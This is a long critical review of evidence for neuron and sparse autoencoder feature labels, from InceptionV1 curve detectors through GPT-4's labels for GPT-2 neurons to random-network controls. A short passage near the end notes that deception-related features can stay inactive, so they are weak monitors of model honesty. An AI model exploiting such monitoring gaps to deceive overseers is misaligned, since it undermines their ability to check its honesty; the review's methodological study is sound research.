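InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) developed several of these arguments at length.

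The first argument is that feature visualisation produces curves every time, even when the program also rewards variety among the images. This is some evidence that the neurons respond to curves and not to something that merely accompanies them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, but its visualisation shows a curve. However, pictures like these suggested the label in the first place, so they are weak evidence against the criticism that the explanation was fitted afterwards.

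The second argument comes from photographs, and *Curve Detectors* extended it well beyond the top-activating examples. For neuron 379, the researchers sampled a fixed number of images from each band of its activation range. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. His categories matched different levels of activation fairly well. This answers the complaint about selected examples well, at least for this neuron, because the researchers chose the images by a sampling rule.

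The results were less tidy than a gallery of selected pictures would have been, because Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that excited the neuron. The researchers visualised which neurons in the previous layer had contributed, saw subtle curves in many of these images, and suggested that the neuron detected curves better than he did. They may be right, but the method is partly circular. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, so a picture of its contributions will tend to contain curves. It would have been more convincing to give the disputed images to new labellers who did not know the hypothesis.

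Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, which raises the question of how to count them. If a neuron has an activation of 500 on one image patch in a thousand and an activation of 5 on one in ten, each group contributes 0.5 to the neuron's average output, although the weak group is a hundred times larger. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. They also reported that the neuron probably fires weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves, again perhaps because of labelling errors. So the evidence is strong that a high activation indicates a curve, but much weaker that the neuron fires strongly whenever a curve is present.

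For the third argument, the researchers drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, radius, colour and background. This test addresses the complaint that labels cannot be refuted, because the label implies definite predictions about such images. The images also played no part in suggesting the label. The best drawings raised activations as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. Angles, which share some of a curve's edges, excited the neurons less than rounder shapes did. The drawings also exposed a flaw, since barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

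The fourth argument concerns the ten neurons as a group. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. An explanation of one neuron therefore correctly predicted the behaviour of its neighbours. This partly answers the complaint that findings do not generalise, though only within one layer of one network. *Curve Detectors* also reported gaps between the preferred orientations, though neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, and found more curve detectors in the gaps.

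The fifth and sixth arguments come from the weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors, arranged along the shape of the curve it prefers, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. This arrangement rotates from one neuron to the next. The rotation is the best reply to Casper's point about the number of possible circuits, because a chance pattern in one pair of neurons would not reappear, rotated to match, throughout a family. In the next layer, detectors for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. This is some evidence that the neurons have a function in the network, although it does not measure how much the network's accuracy depends on them.

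For the seventh argument, the researchers set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these with the natural detectors on drawn curves and found that both responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. This result is the strongest answer to the charge of storytelling, because nobody could work out the weights from a vague or purely decorative story. It shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour. The natural neurons may also do something else, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many small weights.

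The curve detectors also respond, for reasons that remain unexplained, to short lines that stick out at right angles from a curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggest that this might help with wheel spokes, clock markings or fur, or that it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector, which would make it a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. They deserve credit for leaving the question open, since any of the possible uses would have made a plausible label.

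Studying the curve detectors this thoroughly took months rather than the week the researchers had expected, and it covered only ten of roughly seven thousand units. They argue that the long investigation revealed much more detail and produced new techniques, and that the basic function of a family of neurons is usually obvious at a glance, as it was with curves. But they chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw and test, so a correct first impression there is weak evidence that first impressions of neurons deeper in the network are also correct.

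### A forecast about brains

Anyone would also expect to find curve detectors in a vision system. High-low frequency detectors, which are less expected, respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, as when a sharply focused microphone stands against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identified fifteen of them in InceptionV1. Nobody had been looking for them, so the researchers were not simply finding what they expected.

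The neurons passed similar tests with artificial images, and their weights show how they work. One group of earlier neurons responds to fine detail and another to smooth areas, and each detector takes input from one group on one side and the other group on the opposite side. The next layer uses the results mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all about a third of the way through the network. This is better evidence of generality than a single network could give, though these are all image classifiers and the researchers chose which ones to show.

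Olah and colleagues wrote that if researchers could use artificial networks to predict a feature that biologists then found in brains, it would be extremely strong evidence that similar features form everywhere. Curve detectors could not be used for this test, because neuroscientists already believed that brains have them. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

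In 2023 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice. They trained a network to predict how individual neurons respond to images, used it to design varied images that should strongly excite a chosen neuron, and confirmed the effect in living mice. This is essentially feature visualisation applied to a brain, with the necessary check on real neurons. Some neurons responded to a patch with two distinct parts, one containing a texture that could shift position and the other a fixed pattern. The border between the parts tended to match object boundaries where the detail becomes finer or coarser.

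The resemblance is close enough to support the forecast, and because Olah and colleagues named the feature in advance, they could not have picked it from a long list after seeing the mouse data. But the forecast was a passing remark that specified no species, brain area or measure of success. The mouse neurons also differ from the artificial ones, since they respond to a fixed pattern on one side, whereas the artificial neurons respond to smooth areas in general. A firmer test would have stated beforehand what contrast in level of detail a neuron must respond to, then counted how many neurons in the mouse cortex did so.

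## Labels for single neurons in language models

Researchers could test the curve detectors thoroughly because curves are easy to draw and vary. It is harder to vary one concept at a time in a piece of text, and researchers have studied few neurons in language models as closely. Most have only a label, which a person or another model wrote based on text that activates the neuron.

### The sentiment neuron

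One early label had better evidence than that. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which were not marked as favourable or unfavourable. They then ran it on film reviews and used the final values of its 4,096 units to classify each review as positive or negative. A simple threshold on one unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096.

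They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At +1 the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, though some of these contained a sentence of praise. The reviews used to illustrate the neuron came from a set of 100 high-contrast reviews, so they make it look better than it is, but the accuracy figure covers the whole test set.

Radford and colleagues inferred that the sentiment neuron holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Their comparison shows only that the neuron is nearly sufficient, since other units could hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that other units do hold it. They retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron among its inputs. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on long film reviews and rose from 91.76%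 to 91.87% on short ones. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one that used the sentiment neuron alone.

Leavitt and Morcos cite this as evidence that ablating the neuron barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. That goes a little too far, because the network still had the neuron and could use it to compute the other units. The experiment refutes the idea that the information sits in one place, but it doesn't refute the label, since a single unit that comes close to a hundred others is still unusual. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a sentiment neuron, with its sign reversed, when they retrained the network, so the finding was not a fluke of one training run.

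They exposed a different weakness by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of short reviews. The classifier that used all 4,096 units then scored 52.17% on one set, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the units' final values depend heavily on the last words of a short text.

Later research better supports the claim that language models represent sentiment than the claim that a single neuron does so. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of language models, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment, and that interventions confirm its causal role.

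### One BERT neuron, three labels

The sentiment neuron had a test set with known answers. Researchers usually don't have one, so they infer a neuron's label from the examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this method on BERT, a Google language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

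The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the model, from four sources: questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they ranked each source's sentences by how strongly they activated it and kept the top ten. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from the novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each of these three sources alone would have suggested a clear label, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

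Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 randomly drawn sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. However, they also both found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources of text.

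The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together and sentences from each source in their own region. The sentences in each source that most activate a neuron will therefore probably be close together and alike, and the pattern they share can differ between sources without the neuron encoding any of those patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this account. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy. Where annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences were closer to being one another's nearest neighbours than where they saw none. Differences between annotators also contributed, since some reported about nine patterns for every ten sets and others fewer than six.

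The study does not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, as activation rose in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. But these trends run along the whole range of activation, so reading the ten sentences with the most extreme activations is a bad way to find them. The researchers also looked only informally at earlier layers, and labels might be more reliable for neurons that respond to single words than for numbers that summarise a sentence.

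### GPT-4 labels every neuron in GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

GPT-4 first receives five excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, each 64 tokens long according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), and writes a label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, is then given only the label and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless label.

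This procedure addresses two of the usual criticisms better than most case studies do. It tests each label on held-out text, and it covers every neuron, so researchers can't publish only the favorable examples.

A good correlation still does not show that the label captures what the neuron does to the output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter score that the OpenAI team also devised. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

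ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

A label that reproduces the output exactly scores 1, and one that does no better than the average activation scores 0. Calculating this score for every neuron would have taken too much compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

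Most labels scored badly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, and scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those as not very interesting in its summary. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

The team then searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain better, repeatedly adjusting each direction to raise its score. The average score reached 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. Because the team adjusted the directions to score well, those scores are weaker evidence of meaning than the same scores would be for neurons.

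### What a high score can hide

Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "years". In a text of ten million tokens, the neuron fires on 1,000 tokens, and 900 of them are years. The text contains 6,000 years in all. As a detector of years, the neuron has a precision of 900/1,000 = 0.90, which is the share of its firings that are correct. Its recall is 900/6,000 = 0.15, the share of years that it catches. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

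F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.15 / (0.90 + 0.15) ≈ 0.26

This failure would not show up in the top-activating examples. If the neuron fires most strongly on years, the top twenty examples will all be years, and the 5,100 years on which it doesn't fire cannot be among them. Perhaps it fires only on years of birth, in which case "years of birth" would be a much better label.

The OpenAI score used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, but the random ones hardly help. If the years are spread evenly through the text, five excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 15% chance of containing a year that doesn't activate the neuron.

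Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, pointed out this blind spot and measured its effect. They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire, and checked whether the label covered them.

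The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The example above treats the neuron as the detector, which swaps the names but leaves F1 the same.) A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday. Another, which supposedly responded to four-digit years, fired on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another.

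The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels were clearly informative. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 labels had high original scores, and that narrow range would weaken any correlation. Even so, a reader could not have used the score to pick out the better labels in this group.

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test for causal effects. If a neuron represents the year, for example, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. Their tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tense and recalling capital cities.

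They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer. This might be because the model spreads each concept over many neurons, so they also patched groups. Patching groups chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as patching random groups, except on a task with numbers, where it had somewhat more. Groups of the same size chosen by how closely the neurons' activation tracked the concept had a far larger effect, so groups of this size could matter, but choosing by label mostly missed them.

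### How scoring has changed since 2025

More recently, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves, applying two checks to 18 scoring methods in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started with a correct label and the list of inputs that fit it. They then removed half of the list at random to imitate a label that is too narrow, and separately doubled the list with random inputs that didn't fit to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

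The most common method asks people whether the top-activating examples fit the label. It failed the second check, which broadens the label, every time. If a neuron fires on dogs and cats, the label "pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because every top-activating example is an animal. Correlation did well on random inputs, falling for over 99% of neurons in both checks. With the mixture of top-activating and random inputs, however, broadening the label lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons. EleutherAI, a research group that builds labelling tools, gives the example of a simulator that marks the word "stop" in every context and still achieves a high correlation.

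Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation on random inputs, F1 and a few similar measures, and describe their checks as a minimum that a score should pass. A drawback of random inputs is that many neurons fire so rarely that a small sample may not activate them even once.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule can beat GPT-4's simulator without using the label. OpenAI's published data lists each neuron's top-activating excerpts first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that predicts activity in the first five excerpts scored 0.227, whereas GPT-4 with the labels had scored 0.160. The rule has an advantage because Chen devised it after seeing the data. The result does not show that GPT-4 exploited the ordering, but it does mean that a score of 0.2 on these excerpts is no evidence that a label is right.

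Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best score any rule achieves without the label, and checking that shuffled labels score lower. Some labels pass. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer reached 0.331 with labels for sparse autoencoder features and 0.013 with the same labels shuffled.

Newer labelling systems are designed with some of this caution. *NeuronScope* (2026), which labels polysemantic neurons, scores its labels on held-out data. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats a neuron's label as a hypothesis to verify. It criticizes methods built on top-activating examples for ignoring the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function.

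### From a label to a strong hypothesis

Even an accurate label describes only when a neuron fires. Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn such an observation into a testable claim about function by improving one hypothesis in four stages. Their example is about neurons selective for any feature, but the stages apply equally well to the "years" neuron.

| Strength | Original example | Version for the "years" neuron |
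| --- | --- | --- |
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | This neuron is central to how the model handles years |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | The model should contain a neuron that fires mostly on years |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Ablating the neuron should make the model worse at predicting text |
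| Strong | Ablation should lower accuracy on inputs with the feature, in proportion to selectivity; if networks rely more on directions, ablating those should do more damage | Ablating "years" neurons should harm predictions that depend on a year, in proportion to selectivity; if the model spreads years over many neurons, ablating the direction that tracks them should do more damage |

Nobody can refute the very weak version, because "central" could mean almost anything. The weak version could be proved wrong, but it needs a baseline, because a few of the 307,200 neurons searched might fire mostly on years by luck. The average version specifies an experiment, though accuracy could also fall because the neuron has another function. The strong version predicts where the damage should appear and how it should vary between neurons. It also includes a rival explanation that the same experiments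 could support.

Most of GPT-4's labels would need work even to reach the weak stage. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". One neuron supposedly responds to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. If the neuron fires on "lasagne", it is unclear whether that counts for or against the label. Lee and colleagues think that research on causal mechanisms produces more falsifiable hypotheses, but they still rate these as only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

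Defenders reply that a label is a starting hypothesis, and OpenAI presented its labels that way. In its summary, OpenAI warns that the labels describe correlations, could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and leave out the neuron's effects on the rest of the model. OpenAI eventually wants models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a researcher would. As a first step, it had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its labels after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which raised the scores. Leavitt and Morcos also accept intuition as a starting point, and Huang and colleagues grant that the labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses.

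The reply fairly defends the people who wrote the labels, but it does not help someone who treats a label as a finding, for example when deciding which neurons to edit. A starting hypothesis should also save work, and in the patching tests, measuring activations directly was a much better way to find the neurons behind a known concept than searching the labels. The labels are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. A researcher can measure how closely a neuron tracks a concept only after thinking of the concept, and a list of 307,200 rough labels may suggest concepts that nobody had considered.

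## Sparse autoencoder features and tests on random networks

A neuron may be a poor unit to label. A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, which is possible if each concept has its own direction across many neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover the separate directions.

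### From neurons to a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder reads the activations at one place in a model and rewrites them as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight in the sum is the feature's activation. The encoder computes these activations, setting any negative value to zero, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

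loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the list of original activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and f₁ to fₙ are the feature activations, with every direction scaled to length 1. The squared difference measures the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activity, which pushes training towards having only a few active features on each token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If λ were zero, a large dictionary could copy the activations almost perfectly without helping to explain them.

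Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts or to the model's output, so if a feature has a clear meaning or a sensible effect on what the model writes, the training objective doesn't explain it.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Both teams worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

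### The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the typical feature

The most famous feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge. It fires on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

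This was a fair test of the label, because the researchers named the feature from the inputs that activate it and then predicted an effect on the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's ordinary range, so the result shows what the direction can make the model do and is weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

The researchers tested another feature more sceptically. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, so it might have been a feature for Python or for typing errors. But it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It even fired on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. The researchers settled on the label "errors in code". Forcing the feature on made Claude predict an error message for correct code, and forcing it strongly negative made Claude predict what the faulty code would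 have output without the bug.

None of this shows what the other features are like. Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they had straightforward labels, and Bricken and colleagues call their showcased features cherry-picked. Their evidence about the typical feature is separate, and it is better than what most earlier case studies offered.

In the 2023 study, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from eleven bands of activation, from barely active to the maximum, and scored each band out of 14 for how well it fitted an overall interpretation. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. Lower bands fitted the interpretations less well. He rated 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, which is a respectable sample, though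 a second rater from outside the team would have made the result stronger.

The ratings also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, about 11%, because they never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million. Bricken and colleagues say that almost none of the features that fired this rarely were interpretable. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude, using another Claude model to write labels and predict activations on held-out text. The features again did much better.

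Coverage is a weaker point. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, yet about 65% of the largest dictionary's 34 million features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues measured coverage by replacing the small model's layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This kept 79% of the improvement in text prediction that the layer provides over removing it. They consider the percentage an overestimate, since a model trained from scratch with a small layer can do similarly well.

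### The same analysis on random weights

All of this evidence comes from comparing features with neurons, which is a low standard if neurons are almost impossible to interpret. A stricter test compares the features with those from an untrained network.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for saliency maps in 2018. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change completely. Some kinds of map hardly changed, because they mostly traced edges in the photograph.

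Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every trained weight with random numbers of the same average and spread. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. They then trained autoencoders on each version and picked 100 random features from each autoencoder.

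A language model wrote a label for every feature. It then received excerpts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks showed where the feature fired. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored somewhat lower in the smallest. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar.

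The score does discriminate to some degree. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token appeared, even when the token was repeated. Labels for features from this version scored close to 0.5.

The random networks' features did differ from those of trained networks, in a way that the score did not capture. Most of the random networks' features responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on a single token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. Entropy stayed low in random models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Some features of trained models had both high entropy and a good label score, so they fired on tokens that were varied but fitted one description.

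One feature of a random network fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as responding to people or entities with possession of, or authority over, something. This description is a just-so story, because the random weights did not represent any concept of authority.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The text may already have the structure that the autoencoder finds, and a random network may simply pass it on. Suppose that z is a long list, nearly all zeros, recording which few concepts are present, and that the columns of a matrix D are the concepts' directions. The activations are then x = Dz. A layer with random weights W turns them into

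Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z stays the same, so an autoencoder still has a sparse pattern to find. The other possibility is that steps in real layers that this equation leaves out create sparsity themselves. In a small simulation, random networks produced fairly sparse outputs even from inputs with no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

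Either explanation weakens the argument that rich structure must come from the network. Olah and Jermyn's "signal of structure" counts as evidence about the network only if the pattern could not have come from anywhere else, and with language an obvious other source is the human-written text, which is full of recurring words and topics. A clear theme in a feature's examples is therefore poor evidence that the network learned anything.

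The control does not undermine other evidence. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the name of a function in code if the function performs addition. It fires on "bar" when "bar" adds two numbers, and also when "bar" calls another function that adds them, but not when the other function multiplies. It is hard to see how random weights could do this. Although this is a single, selected feature, it is enough to show that such features exist.

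Trained networks also differ from random ones in how their features affect the output. A random network can have features that fire on recognisable things, but its output has no sensible relation to them. Bricken and colleagues ran a version of this control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their small model. Heap and colleagues cite that study as finding that automated scores distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one, but its appendix reports mixed results. When Claude predicted activations from the labels, features from the shuffled model had the higher median score, because so many of them were trivial single-token features. When Claude instead used a label to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely, the median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one.

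In another favourable result, Adam Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that chess concepts such as a knight fork don't appear as rare, distinct items in the input, as many concepts in language do. If they are right, researchers are unusually likely to be misled by autoencoder features when they study language models.

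### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 directions active on average. Some directions were common and others very rare, as concepts in text are. Four popular kinds of autoencoder reconstructed these activations well but missed most of the directions. All four accounted for 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones.

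They then trained autoencoders on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while freezing one part at random values. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions. In another they let each direction move only a little from its random start, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. These are the scores for one common kind of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma:

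| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one feature | Editing one fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. The detection result arises because the test picks whichever of the dictionary's 73,728 features best tracks a concept such as sentiment. With that many to choose from, some random feature will track the concept fairly well, much as a large enough layer will yield six good pictures.

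Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the frozen versions match fully trained autoencoders. Across both models, they made 30 comparisons on each measure. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for detection and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so real differences in the rest could easily have failed to reach significance.

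Scores on the editing test also need careful interpretation. The test might replace feature values in a sentence about Paris with those from "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their similar scores there probably mean only that none of the edits worked.

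The version with the best results is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a perpendicular one. A direction can meet that requirement and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training favours, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these features could learn a good deal. Tightening the requirement to 0.95 lowers the maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31. The scores then fell to 0.64 for detection and 0.68 for editing, which are still close to the scores from full training.

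Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measurements, and say explicitly that the results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say the same about theirs. I think both are right, because the controls show only that a high average score doesn't prove that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

### Features that stay silent

Sensitivity is how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label. The "years" neuron lacked it, since it missed most years.

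Bricken and colleagues checked it for a few features that are easy to define. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired, and 98% at high activations. The feature missed the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", on which a different feature fired. The Arabic feature's activation had a 0.74 correlation with the presence of Arabic script. The corresponding correlations were 0.55 for a Hebrew feature and 0.38 for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The researchers attribute the low base64 figure mostly to their automatic test, which also accepted other kinds of code.

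Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure the sensitivity of abstract features, because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one, on average, on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. This is close to the easiest possible test, because the sentence defines the bridge.

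In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Claire Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, then checking whether the feature fired on them. Many features with clear meanings often failed to fire, even though people confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which is a drawback because larger dictionaries are the usual remedy for missing concepts.

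The sparsity penalty can produce such gaps by itself. Suppose a French recipe has activation 3 on a "French" feature and 4 on a "cooking" feature, and their directions are perpendicular. The penalty is 7λ. A single "French cooking" feature pointing along the combined direction would give the same reconstruction with activation √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "French" feature stops firing on French recipes. Its top-activating examples would still all be French. David Chanin and colleagues found a similar effect, which they call feature absorption, in features for a word's first letter. A feature for words beginning with S can fail to fire on "short" because a feature for "short" also encodes its first letter.

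Gaps like these matter most to someone who wants to use features to detect problems such as deception. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and warned against reading too much into their existence. If such a feature can be inactive on text that fits its label, its inactivity is not good evidence that a model is being honest.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary may be useful even if it doesn't contain the model's true concepts. Researchers can test this by using it for a task and comparing it with methods that need less compute to do the same task. The results in 2025 were mostly disappointing.

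Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, AxBench, for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, it worked better to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on feature activations in conditions where they expected features to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results when it tried to detect harmful requests, and in March 2025 it announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

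Defenders reasonably reply that these tasks begin with a known concept and labelled examples of it, so a method that uses the labels directly ought to beat a dictionary built without them. Huang and colleagues' patching tests on neurons were consistent with this. Defenders see an autoencoder as similar to a clustering method, which gives a rough first look at unfamiliar data and suggests hypotheses that other methods can test. A later reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, also disputes the results themselves, arguing that autoencoders can win at steering.

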